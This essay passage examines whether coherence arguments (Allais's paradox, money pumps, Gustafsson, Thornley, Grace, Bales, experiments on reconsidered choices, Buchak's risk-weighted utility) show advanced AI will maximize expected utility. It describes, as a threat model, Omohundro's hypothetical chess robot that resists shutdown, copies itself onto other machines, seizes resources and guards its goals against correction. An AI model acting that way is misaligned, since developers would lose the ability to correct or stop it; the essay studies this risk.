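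One commenter on the first post avoided the money pump without changing either preference. Knowing that they would pay to move the switch back after noon, they decided to leave it at A from the start. They lose no money this way, though they would still rather have had the 33% chance of $27,000.

Yudkowsky also linked incoherent choices to a failure to pursue goals. Someone who repeatedly drives from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose may enjoy the ride, but nobody could describe her as trying to get somewhere. He adapted this example from Omohundro, who used it to make a prediction about machines.

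### Omohundro's prediction

Omohundro ran a company, Self-Aware Systems, that was trying to build software able to understand and improve itself. In a September 2007 talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI, he began with the problem of predicting a system that can rewrite itself, since understanding the current version may not tell you much about the next one (Omohundro 2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*). He thought the economics of von Neumann and Morgenstern could solve this problem. He found it ironic that the rational agent in economics is sometimes called *Homo economicus*, since it is a poor model of humans and would be a much better model of AIs.

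Von Neumann and Savage started from axioms that they expected a rational person to accept. Omohundro saw no reason why an AI that had developed in some complicated way would have to obey them, so he based his argument on wasted resources instead. He defined a vulnerability as anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit from the system's own point of view. By resources he meant space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), which all computation and physical action need.

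A driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley is vulnerable, because she will burn fuel driving in circles. So is a gambler who accepts a set of bets on which the bookmaker profits wherever the roulette wheel stops. Omohundro said that a system with no vulnerabilities of these kinds must behave as a rational economic agent, with a utility function for its preferences and a probability distribution for its beliefs. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk* (2009), the text of another of his lectures, adds that the system must update its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence.

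He claimed that systems of any starting design, including neural networks, theorem-provers and programs bred by simulated evolution, would converge on this form as they improved themselves.

Omohundro explained why people aren't fully rational by arguing that evolution makes animals rational only in situations that actually occur. He described a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and flew into the bumper for hours, every day for a month. If the species had evolved among shiny bumpers, the males that ignored them would have had more offspring and the habit would have died out. Omohundro thought human irrationality likewise showed up in situations that were rare during our evolution. A self-improving system could consider situations that hadn't happened yet and fix its weaknesses in advance.

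### Later versions of the argument

Yudkowsky developed the argument further in the essay "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities" (2019). In one example, a hospital spends $1 million to save one patient but refuses to spend $100,000 to save another. It could save more people with the same budget by moving the money, so it loses even if nobody tricks it. To avoid this kind of waste, the hospital has to trade money against lives at a consistent rate, and so it behaves as if it had a utility function over both.

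His Arbital article "Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent" extended the claim to any agent shaped by strong enough optimization, whether the agent or something else did the optimizing. The claim is only that such agents appear coherent to people. If people can see that an agent is wasting resources, a process much better than people at finding waste should already have removed it. The agent could still have violations of coherence that people can't spot.

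The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a wider readership with *Superintelligence* (2014), which relies less on the theorems. He argued that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, including better reasoning, which would make them more likely to achieve those goals. On this view, agents become more coherent as part of becoming more competent in general.

### The argument in steps

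These versions share roughly the following structure:

1. An agent whose choices violate the axioms will, in some situations, lose resources and get nothing it values in return.
2. A capable system, or the process that produces it, will detect such losses and remove them.
3. Removing the losses requires satisfying the axioms.
4. So a capable AI will choose approximately as if it were maximizing expected utility.

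Philosophers dispute the first premise, especially for agents that plan ahead or have incomplete preferences. The third premise is easy to overlook, but an agent may be able to stop the losses without adopting the axioms. The commenter who left the switch alone kept both preferences and still avoided paying.

Even if all three premises hold, we can infer little from them about which utility function the AI will end up with. The penny-switch player can become consistent by choosing A twice or B twice, and the driver can do so by reversing any one of her three preferences. An AI that made its own preferences consistent would face the same kind of choice, and it might not choose what its developers would have.

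Omohundro's "resource balance principle" also limits the second premise. Under this principle, an efficient system divides its resources so that a little more would bring the same benefit whichever part receives it. By that standard, a system should stop looking for violations once the search uses more resources than the violations waste. This is a reason to expect only approximate coherence, and the argument doesn't establish how close the approximation will be.

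### Three ways to lose a violation

The plausibility of the second premise depends on what process removes the violations. Omohundro mainly had self-modification in mind, in which the system examines how it makes decisions, finds a situation where it would lose, and rewrites itself. This could remove a violation that has never caused a loss, since the system only has to imagine the situation. But the system has to understand itself well enough to find the problem, and be able to change itself without breaking something else.

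Training can also remove violations without the system having to detect them. Developers reward a model for good results and adjust it to get more reward, so a habit that loses reward tends to disappear. This is closer to evolution than to Omohundro's self-improving machine. By his reasoning about the bird, training should leave violations in situations it doesn't include. Training can also favour a violation, because a language model is first trained to predict text that people have written, and to predict people's answers to Allais's questions it has to reproduce their pattern of choices.

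Natural selection has had a long time to remove the pattern from people but hasn't, and readers discussed why in MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Zut Allais!* (2011), a thread on the forum LessWrong. One suggested that a preference for certainty protects people from cheats. If someone promises you a certain $24,000 and doesn't pay, everyone knows he lied, but if he promised a 33/34 chance of $27,000, he can say you were unlucky. Paul Christiano, later a prominent alignment researcher, pointed out that people assign 97% probability to things that happen only 70% of the time, so they have good reason to treat "97%" as much worse than certain. He thought selection wouldn't correct this until people made serious decisions by explicitly calculating expected values.

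No one in the thread tested either explanation, but both describe a way for a violation to survive strong selection. It can be useful in the environment where it developed, or it can compensate for another error. Training could preserve violations in AI systems for the same reasons. Christiano's explanation would not apply to an AI that calculates expected values from accurate probabilities, which is some support for the idea that more capable systems will be more coherent.

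Competition between systems could also make AI more coherent, since companies may abandon an AI that wastes money, and other agents may exploit it until it has nothing left. This requires someone to notice the weakness and profit from it, and the loss has to matter compared with the other differences between competitors. A trading program that loses a few cents to inconsistency but forecasts prices better than its rivals will probably outlast them. Markets haven't rid people of choice anomalies, but competition could work faster on AIs, since a company can replace every copy of a program in a day.

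### What the conclusion is used for

Omohundro first used the conclusion to predict how AI systems would behave. If a system maximizes expected utility, you can forecast its behaviour by asking which action would most increase it, without having to predict the system's exact plan. A passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* says that a superintelligence might find strategies nobody had thought of, but that we can predict the kinds of means it would seek.

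Omohundro called these means "drives", and in the 2007 talk he listed efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity. Omohundro (2008) illustrates them with a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off, breaks into other machines to copy itself, and takes resources without regard for anyone's safety, though nobody programmed it to do so. If its utility is the number of games it wins, it can't win any while switched off, and more computing power would help it win more.

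The same reasoning leads to stable goals. Suppose engineers want to change a chess-playing robot so that it values playing checkers instead. The robot evaluates the change with its current utility function, which counts only chess wins. The modified robot would win fewer chess games, so the current one has a reason to prevent the change. Omohundro expected such systems to store copies of their utility functions in safe places. If this is right, developers who give a capable AI the wrong goal may find it hard to correct, which is why the argument matters so much to alignment researchers.

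Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An agent won't follow a drive that explicitly conflicts with its main goals, and the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) says that some exceptional systems will want to modify their utility functions. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI with general abilities might change its goals in order to cooperate, bargain, make promises or resist blackmail. If other agents can partly observe its utility function, it may do better with a different one. For example, an agent that visibly values keeping its word is easier to make a deal with. Competition, which is supposed to make AIs coherent, could therefore make their goals less stable.

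The theorems also don't establish the forecasts about shutdown and resources, because the axioms allow any goal. An AI that cares only about finishing a report by five o'clock can satisfy all of them and have no reason to object to being switched off at six. The forecasts require an AI that cares about how the world turns out over a long period, which is much closer to sustained pursuit than to axiom coherence. Developers may create such an AI directly by training systems on long tasks, in which case the danger doesn't depend on the argument from money pumps. But a system could also become more coherent in its choices without becoming more attached to a long-term goal.

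### Strong and weak forms

In Yudkowsky's strong form of the view, a sufficiently powerful AI will look to us like an expected utility maximizer, and almost any such agent would be extremely dangerous unless its designers got its goals right. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares focus more on training. They argue that training AIs to succeed at difficult tasks will produce systems that behave as though they want things and pursue those things tenaciously.

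Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, defended a weaker claim in "What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?" (2021). She argued that the coherence arguments suggest some pressure towards coherence, and perhaps towards more goal-directed behaviour in systems that are already somewhat goal-directed, but don't show that advanced AI must satisfy the axioms or have goals at all. Unlike the strong form, her claim allows that an advanced AI might still make some of the choices Allais described, if the pressure is weak or something else outweighs it.

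Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) shows that much of the worry does not depend on the axioms. His argument concerns systems that use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. People do this despite their choice anomalies, and an AI could too. Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" theory departs further from Yudkowsky's view, because it predicts that AIs will become less coherent as they become more intelligent.

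## Does breaking the axioms cost an agent anything?

The forecast that advanced AI will be coherent starts from the claim that an agent whose choices violate the axioms will, in some situations, lose resources and get nothing in return. Whether this happens to an agent that makes Allais's choices depends on how it treats its own later decisions.

### Three choosers and a dealer

In Allais's lottery, option C pays 100 million francs on tickets 1 to 11, and option D pays 500 million on tickets 2 to 11. Neither pays anything on the other tickets. Suppose a woman has the common preferences. She prefers D to C, but she prefers option A, a certain 100 million, to option B, which has a higher average payoff and a small risk of paying nothing.

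She holds C, and a dealer tells her in advance about two trades. Before the draw, she can pay him 1,000 francs to swap C for D. After the draw, he will tell her only whether her ticket is 11 or lower. If it is and she holds D, she has a 10/11 chance of 500 million. She can then pay him another 1,000 francs to swap that gamble for a certain 100 million.

```
Pay 1,000 to swap C for D?
├── No: keep C
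└── Yes: the dealer draws a ticket
    ├── 12 to 100 (89%): nothing
    └── 1 to 11 (11%): pay 1,000 to swap the gamble for a certain 100 million?
        ├── No: 10/11 chance of 500 million
        └── Yes: 100 million
```

If she reaches the second question, she would rather have the certain 100 million, for the same reason that she chose A. (Allais's two choices don't strictly imply this. But if she preferred the gamble, the dealer could run the same scheme with A and B.)

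A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best at the start without asking whether she will want to follow it later. The plan that looks best is to buy D and keep it, so she pays 1,000 francs. If the dealer then announces a low ticket, she changes her mind and pays another 1,000. C would have paid her the same prizes, so she has lost 1,000 or 2,000 francs whichever ticket comes up. The player who paid twice to move Yudkowsky's penny switch was a naive chooser.

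A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards from the last decision (backward induction). She predicts that if she bought D, she would later swap the gamble for the certain 100 million, so she would have paid only to end up with C. She therefore keeps C and loses no money, but she misses out on D, which she would have bought for 1,000 francs if she could have trusted herself to keep it.

A *resolute* chooser makes a plan and keeps to it. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. The resolute chooser buys D, and when the dealer offers her the certain 100 million francs, she refuses because she planned to keep the gamble, even though at that moment she would rather have the money. She gets the option she wanted at the start, at a price she was happy to pay.

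### Gustafsson's defence of independence

Only the naive chooser is certain to lose money in this tree, but Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* contains schemes in which foresight itself causes a loss. Suppose the woman starts with D, and the later swap for a certain 100 million is free. Before the draw, the dealer offers to cancel that swap for 1,000 francs. The sophisticated chooser predicts that she would take the swap if it were still available, which would leave her with C. She prefers D to C by more than 1,000 francs, so she pays him to cancel it. She could have kept D for nothing by refusing both offers, so she is 1,000 francs poorer than she would have been, whichever ticket comes up.

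The resolute chooser refuses both offers and keeps D. The naive chooser also refuses to pay, because she expects to keep D, and later takes the certain 100 million. This leaves her with C, which she likes less than D, but it isn't a sure loss, because C pays more than D on ticket 1.

Another of Gustafsson's schemes needs only the two choices that Allais's respondents made. The woman holds a deal that depends on a coin toss: heads gives her C and tails gives her B, which are the two options she likes less. After the toss, the dealer will offer to swap C for D, or B for A, for 2,000 francs, and she will accept either way. Her overall odds before and after the swaps are:

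| Prize | Heads C, tails B | Heads D, tails A |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 5% | 5% |
| 100 million | 50% | 50% |
| Nothing | 45% | 45% |

The swaps leave her odds unchanged and cost her 2,000 francs. A sophisticated chooser can work this out before the toss. If the dealer then offers to go away for 1,000 francs, she will accept, because she would rather pay 1,000 for those odds than 2,000. She has again paid for odds she could have kept for free.

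The same trick works with Ellsberg's urn. Suppose she gets the bet on red or yellow if a coin lands heads, and the bet on black if it lands tails. Whichever colour is drawn, exactly one side of the coin wins, so she has an even chance of $100. After heads she would pay to swap to black or yellow, and after tails she would pay to swap to red. The new bets also give her an even chance.

The scheme's only assumption about her attitude to risk is that she prefers the same odds with a smaller fee. Even the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends Allais's choices, accepts a stronger principle. The scheme also avoids a common objection to backward induction, that someone who has already chosen irrationally has little reason to expect her next choice to be rational. She pays at the first step and the scheme ends there, so Gustafsson doesn't have to assume that she would keep reasoning well after a mistake.

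This conclusion doesn't cover the whole theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires a stronger version of independence than the coin scheme supports, and Gustafsson's case for that version also assumes completeness and transitivity. For continuity, he found only what he calls almost a money-pump argument. Someone who won't accept even the smallest risk of a terrible outcome will pay a fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of it. That may be foolish, but she does get a lower risk for her money.

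### Why stick to a plan?

None of these schemes works against a resolute chooser. To rule her out, Gustafsson relies on a principle called Decision-Tree Separability, according to which whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available at that point in the tree. Once the dealer has announced a low ticket, the other 89 tickets are no longer possible, so under this principle they shouldn't affect her choice. She should choose between a certain 100 million and a 10/11 chance of 500 million according to which she prefers.

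He considers several ways of being resolute and rejects them all:

- She could simply act against her preference. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because her preference at that point already reflects everything she cares about.
- She could change her preference when she makes the plan. Then she has given up the combination of preferences he was criticising, and his argument has succeeded.
- She could make herself unable to deviate, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. But that is an extra option, which the dealer's offer didn't include, and it might come at a price.
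- She could come to care about keeping to her plan for its own sake. Gustafsson compares this to caring about sunk costs.

The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that the parts of a decision tree a person has left behind can matter. In his example, which Gustafsson discusses, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. The coin comes up for Abigail. If only the remaining options counted, the mother should now want to toss again, and then again, but obviously she should give Abigail the treat. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets it after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets it because her mother picked her" are different outcomes. If we include how the child was chosen in the description of each outcome, the past no longer matters separately.

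The Allais chooser might make the same reply, and say that getting nothing after turning down a certain fortune is a different outcome from just getting nothing. Gustafsson allows us to treat two outcomes as different only if a rational person may care about the difference. He thinks she may care about fairness but not about whether she followed a plan. That judgement about what is worth caring about doesn't follow from the axioms.

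His case against resolute choice is fairly convincing for a person. "Because I planned to" is a weak reason for her to keep the gamble when she could have 100 million francs instead. His case is less convincing as a forecast about machines, because engineers can build a program that carries out whole plans and never reconsiders them. The objection about Odysseus doesn't apply either, since a program built this way from the start never has to decide whether to bind itself, and nobody can charge it for doing so. Such a program could make both of Allais's choices and still avoid the dealer's schemes.

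### Do the theorems predict losses?

Writers on AI safety have often said that "coherence theorems" prove an agent must maximize expected utility or else follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in no way. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the theorems these writers cite and found that none proves the claim.

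Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's implies anything about what happens to an agent that violates the axioms. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they apply to agents whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, and they don't constrain preferences. The complete class theorem in statistics comes closest because it links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley also found that Omohundro's derivation of expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities left out completeness and continuity.

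Only money-pump arguments connect violations of the axioms to losses, and they depend on assumptions that an agent might not meet, such as separability. Gustafsson uses these arguments to conclude that rational agents are *required* to satisfy the axioms, while the writers on AI use them to conclude that advanced systems *will* satisfy the axioms.

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong. The dispute may come partly from the word "theorem". In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes a family of results in which eliminating one kind of self-defeating behaviour corresponds to imposing one kind of consistency. Calling these results theorems is reasonable, even given Thornley's criticism. But they lead to expected utility maximization only if each kind of inconsistency is self-defeating, and whether violating independence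 is self-defeating still depends on how the agent handles plans.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), accepted that an agent that departs from the theory must be following a dominated strategy. He objected that we still learn nothing about how the agent will behave, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function.

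A creature that lies on the ground and twitches can be described as perfectly maximizing a utility function over complete histories of the world. The function assigns 1 to whatever the creature does in each situation and 0 to anything else. Yet the creature has no goal in any ordinary sense and no use for money or power. Defining utility over complete histories also makes money pumps disappear. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't been money-pumped, because she wanted the trip.

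Gustafsson can answer this with his rule about which outcomes count as different, but the rule concerns what a rational agent may care about. We can't assume that a machine will care only about those things, so predicting its behaviour requires separate evidence about its goals.

A reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, argues that if it is *useful* to model a system as an expected utility maximizer, its behaviour will seem goal-directed. This seems right. We can only write down the twitching creature's utility function after we know every twitch, so the function predicts nothing, whereas saying that a chess program wants to win lets us predict a great deal from a very short description. But the theorems don't show whether an advanced AI will be more like the chess program, which is an empirical question.

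In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) agreed that coherence rules out no behaviour but argued that it can still make some behaviour more likely. She also distinguished a system that looks coherent from one that is coherent given what it actually wants. For example, suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars, one enjoying the view and the other arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

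Her more realistic example is a program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for an evening membership with morning classes it can't attend. We could invent a utility function that this sequence maximizes. But if the program's goals are to get a good membership and save money, and it weighs them differently each time, then it or its makers have a reason to change it. An ordinary salesman could cause this without setting out to exploit the program.

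Grace guessed that a system reformed in this way would usually want much the same things as before but waste less effort on internal conflict, and so pursue its goals more forcefully. She didn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. It evidently hasn't made people coherent, but she adds that well-designed computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans hundreds of thousands of years, so the human record may be a poor guide to machines. The pressure also depends on whether the system has anything like preferences, and whether it or its makers can notice a conflict and fix it.

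### How often does anyone meet the dealer?

Gustafsson thinks it doesn't matter how likely someone is to meet an exploiter. If certain preferences would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation, he concludes that they are irrational in every situation, because rationality shouldn't depend on luck. He says he isn't trying to show that such preferences are likely to have bad effects. He is also untroubled by evidence that people don't let anyone money-pump them for long, since someone who changes her preferences to stop the losses has learned the lesson. This is fair in an argument about rationality, but the argument about AI is different, because selection can only remove a weakness that has bad effects in practice.

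The dealer's schemes take a lot of arranging. For the coin scheme, he has to know the woman's preferences, control when she learns the result, and find her holding a coin toss between the two options she likes less. Almost nobody would have one by chance, so he would probably have to give it to her first. He also can't charge her more than the swaps are worth to her. The philosopher Adam Bales, who examined the argument for coherent AI in 2023, argues that nobody benefits from immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation. An exploiter has to know about the weakness, want to use it, and have whatever the agent would trade for.

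Bales also points out that coherent preferences offer little protection against the ways people usually take advantage of each other. An agent that satisfies every axiom can still lose out to a fraudster who lies, an employer who pays low wages because it has no competitors, or a trader who uses better information to buy cheaply.

AI systems may be easier to exploit than people in one respect. Someone can test thousands of offers on a copy of a model that doesn't remember the earlier ones, and a weakness in one copy exists in all of them. This makes a money pump easier to find and more profitable to use, though it also makes it easier for developers to find the weakness first.

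Bales offers company boards as evidence that somewhat incoherent agents can survive competition. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. If the board decides by majority vote, its preferences are circular, yet boards vote this way in highly competitive markets. This is only weak evidence, because rival companies' boards vote the same way, so none of them gains an advantage. But it suggests that exploiters of circular preferences are rare enough, or easy enough to avoid, that companies haven't had to abandon voting.

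Removing violations also has drawbacks. Developers could instead improve a system's forecasting or fraud detection, which might save it more money for the same effort. Full coherence can require enormous calculations. A system's own preferences may also count against reform. Bales imagines an AI with circular preferences that designs its successor. A coherent successor must lack one of those preferences, so it will sometimes pay for an option that the original AI considers worse. An Allais chooser would have a similar problem, because she would have to give up either A or D to become consistent, and she likes both.

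A local patch may therefore require less change than full coherence. For agents that violate completeness, another disputed axiom, because they can't compare some options, Thornley proposes the rule that an agent should never choose something it ranks below an option it has already turned down. He argues that such an agent can follow this rule without ever acting against its preferences. An Allais chooser sometimes couldn't, because after she refuses to pay for D, the rule requires her to keep the gamble when she would rather have the certain 100 million. For her, the rule amounts to resolute choice. But she only needs it when someone offers her a series of trades, and she can make every other decision as she did before.

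Unlike full coherence, a patch covers only the schemes its designer thought of, and a cleverer dealer may find another. How much this matters depends on who the system deals with. Yudkowsky claimed only that a highly optimized agent would look coherent to people, and resisting the money pumps that people can devise would be enough for that.

Bales suggests that an AI might behave like an expected utility maximizer only in the situations it is most likely to face, or those where someone is most likely to exploit it. A purchasing program that places thousands of orders a day would then value steel and shipping consistently, because suppliers would quickly exploit any inconsistency. The same program could still choose A and D when offered Allais's tickets, because nothing in its work would have penalised that pair of choices.

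## Do people regard their own violations as mistakes?

Someone who makes both of Allais's choices may never meet a dealer who can exploit them to take her money. She might still give one up if she thought it over and decided it was a mistake, like an error in addition. If most people would do this, a machine that learned its values from people and reasoned better than they do should drop the pattern even if no one exploits it. If people still want both A and D after thinking it over, better reasoning gives the machine no reason to drop either.

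### Allais's rational man

Allais meant his problem to show that the choices were reasonable. Mongin reconstructed his argument from his writings and the proceedings of the Paris conference. There, a mostly American group led by Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson debated three French critics, Allais, Massé and Morlat. Hardly anyone defended expected utility as a description of how people actually choose. Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" for that purpose, and only Friedman made a sustained attempt to defend it that way. Allais thought the open question was whether a *rational* person had to follow the theory. The axioms couldn't settle that, because one can also ask whether a rational person has to accept them.

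Allais first defined rationality abstractly. Under his definition, a rational person's choices form a ranking, she uses objective probabilities where they exist, and she never passes up a gamble that gives her a better chance of reaching every level of prize. These conditions are too weak to imply expected utility theory. A defender of the theory could reply that the definition leaves out part of what rationality requires, so Allais also looked at the choices of people whom everyone agrees are rational, and his lottery belongs to this part of the argument.

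Allais gave two reasons why such people might choose A and D. A very prudent person will take a certain fortune over a gamble that might leave her with nothing, but she has no certainty to protect when both options will probably pay nothing. He also thought that the chances in a gamble complement each other, which independence rules out. On this view, the value of eleven tickets that pay 100 million depends on whether the other 89 also pay 100 million or pay nothing.

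Morlat had given another example at the conference. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of the guillotine, a 49% chance of 1,000 francs and a 50% chance of 2,000 francs. She can raise the 2,000 francs to a million if she accepts a 2% chance of the guillotine and a 48% chance of 1,000 francs. Many people refuse. But if they start with a 49% chance of the guillotine and a 1% chance of 1,000 francs, they accept the same trade, because 49% and 50% seem almost the same. Both trades change the odds in the same way, so expected utility theory requires the same answer to both. Morlat said that he had heard this pair of answers from many people and didn't find it unreasonable.

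Allais's way of finding rational people was weak. He picked them himself, mainly decision theorists and students, and critics later mocked him for treating academic standing as proof of rationality. By his own count, 46% of the answers to his lottery violated expected utility, a lower share than for other problems in the same questionnaire. So more than half of his respondents didn't choose A and D, the pair he was defending. His results could support the claim that a rational person *may* choose A and D, but they give little support to the stronger claim, which he was sometimes drawn to, that a prudent person *should*.

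### Savage changes his answer

The lottery doesn't appear in the conference proceedings. Allais apparently presented it to Savage in an informal conversation at the meeting, and Savage chose A and D. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage explained how he had changed his mind.

Savage devised the layout of 100 numbered tickets. He set aside tickets 12 to 100, because the two gambles in each pair pay the same on them. Both problems then offer a choice between a certain 100 million and a 10/11 chance of 500 million. (Savage used dollars and somewhat different sums.) He preferred the certain prize, so he kept A and switched from D to C. He still felt drawn to his original answers, but he wrote that in reversing his preference "I have corrected an error".

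In 1972 Ole Hagen, who later edited a book with Allais on the paradox, objected that the gambles specify only odds, and that Savage had chosen a convenient way to assign them to tickets. Suppose D pays on tickets 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11. Its odds are the same, but C and D now agree only on tickets 12 to 90. If we ignore those tickets, the choice between C and D no longer looks like the choice between A and B, so Savage's argument doesn't apply.

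Hagen's example doesn't justify Allais's pattern. A person who cares only about the odds must be indifferent between the two versions of D, so if seeing the tickets leads her to prefer C to one version, she should prefer it to the other as well. But the example suggests that Savage changed his mind because of how he described the problem, and someone who saw a different description might have felt no need to correct anything.

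Savage was also an unusual subject, because he was building a theory on the axiom he had just broken. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) argued that Savage's case for the axioms as standards of good choice relied on assumptions that experiments had since refuted.

### Showing people the axioms

In the late 1960s and 1970s, a few researchers tried something like Savage's procedure on other people. Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968) gave 38 business people choices of this kind, and about 40% made the choices Allais described. He then showed them written arguments on each side and interviewed them. In the interviews, the participants moved towards the axioms, but they may have been deferring to the interviewer.

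Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) therefore replaced the interview with a second round of choices. They put Allais's problem to 29 people and gave each of them an argument against their choice. Those who had chosen A and D read reasoning like Savage's, and those who had followed the theory read reasoning like Allais's. After reading the arguments, 17 of the 29 chose A and D.

In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky asked 39 other people to read and rate the arguments before making any choices. They tended to rate Allais's reasoning higher but then mostly chose in line with expected utility. In a later study by MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson, 10 of 19 subjects never violated expected utility theory on problems like Allais's, yet on average they rated its rules lower than a rule that favoured certainty. So the arguments people approve of don't reliably predict their choices.

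In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) ran an experiment that measured separately whether people approve of a rule and whether they follow it. Their 110 subjects, mostly Ohio State University students, went through three stages.

1. They saw rules drawn with coloured circles, where each circle stood for an unspecified gamble with prizes between $0 and $30. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. The rules included six axioms and the opposite of each one. The opposite of transitivity, for example, was that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then C is preferred to A.
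2. They made 33 choices between actual gambles, which the experimenters had taken from earlier studies because people often broke the axioms on them.
3. Whenever their choices broke a rule they had selected, they saw the two side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

Any decision at any stage could determine a subject's payment. On average, about 85% of subjects selected each axiom and about 10% selected its opposite. For independence, 83% selected the axiom and 14% selected its opposite. But people who selected an axiom broke it about as often as those who didn't.

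The table shows what people did when they saw a conflict. In the remaining cases, they changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices but still broke the rule.

| Rule (number of conflicts) | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed their choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms (468) | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Same choice when asked again (52) | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Transitivity (41) | 17% | 5% | 66% |
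| Independence (96) | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Opposite of independence (29) | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online (471) | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of independence, online (216) | 41% | 22% | 31% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and an axiom, they sided with the axiom nearly four times in five, but the rate varied widely between axioms. People readily fixed a circular preference, or an answer that had changed when they saw the same question again. They were much less willing to give up choices that broke independence, the axiom Allais attacked.

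The online rows come from a follow-up with 500 people, and they weaken the case for independence further. People who had selected independence changed their choices to fit it no more often than people who had selected its opposite changed theirs to fit that, so the revisions don't show that people recognised independence as the better rule. Many participants may not have understood independence, which is arguably the most complex of the six rules.

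Not every unresolved conflict reflects a considered preference. The most popular axiom, which 90% of subjects selected, forbids choosing a gamble when another gives a better chance of reaching every level of prize. Those subjects still left 49% of their violations of it in place. Hardly anyone would defend those choices, so some people were probably tired or confused, or didn't think the change was worth the effort.

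### Why the results differ

Slovic and Tversky found that many people stand by their violations, while Nielsen and Rehbeck found that many people correct them. The two studies disagree less about independence, because most violations of it remained in both studies after people had a chance to reconsider. Nielsen and Rehbeck's overall correction rate is higher because it includes axioms like transitivity, whose violations people willingly corrected.

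The studies also asked people different things. Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments about a specific gamble where one option was a certain fortune. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people to commit to a general rule while the gambles were shown only as coloured circles, and later reminded them of it. A rule is easy to accept when you see nothing that counts against it. But people who accepted a rule in advance are correcting themselves by their own standard, while people who have just read a persuasive paragraph may be giving in to the experimenter's. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) similarly separates recent experiments that first seek approval for the axioms in the abstract from those that confront people directly.

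Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study also included a test of cognitive reflection, made up of problems whose obvious answer is wrong. When people with below-average scores made choices that conflicted with independence, 36% changed their choices and 17% dropped the axiom. Among people with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the axiom. If violating independence were a plain error, we would expect more reflective people to correct it more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that the pattern is only a correlation, but it gives no support to the view that clearer thinking leads people to independence.

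### The case for keeping both choices

The philosopher Lara Buchak gives a detailed defence of Allais's choices in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). To a person's utilities and probabilities, Buchak adds a third ingredient: how much weight the person gives to a chance of doing better than the worst that could happen. A function r turns each probability into such a weight, between 0 and 1. For a gamble with three possible prizes, the risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is:

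REU = u(worst) + r(chance of at least the middle prize) × [u(middle) − u(worst)] + r(chance of the best prize) × [u(best) − u(middle)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so that a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%.

If this person's utility is the square root of her winnings in millions of francs, then 100 million has a utility of 10, and 500 million has a utility of about 22.4.

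| | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: 100 million for certain | 10 | 10 |
| B: 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million | 0.99² × 10 + 0.10² × 12.4 ≈ 9.92 | 11.1 |
| C: 11% chance of 100 million | 0.11² × 10 ≈ 0.12 | 1.1 |
| D: 10% chance of 500 million | 0.10² × 22.4 ≈ 0.22 | 2.2 |

An expected utility maximizer with these utilities chooses B and D, while the cautious person chooses A and D. For her, a drop in probability from 100% to 99% lowers the weight by 0.02, and a drop from 11% to 10% lowers it by only 0.002.

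The cumulative version of prospect theory uses the same mathematics for gains, but Buchak interprets it differently. Prospect theory's weights describe how people respond to probabilities, whether or not they should. Buchak's chooser knows that 1% is 1%. She cares about the spread of a gamble's outcomes as well as their average, because she will live through only one of them. This attitude is hard to dismiss as confusion, although some of the dealer's schemes would work on a chooser who follows the formula.

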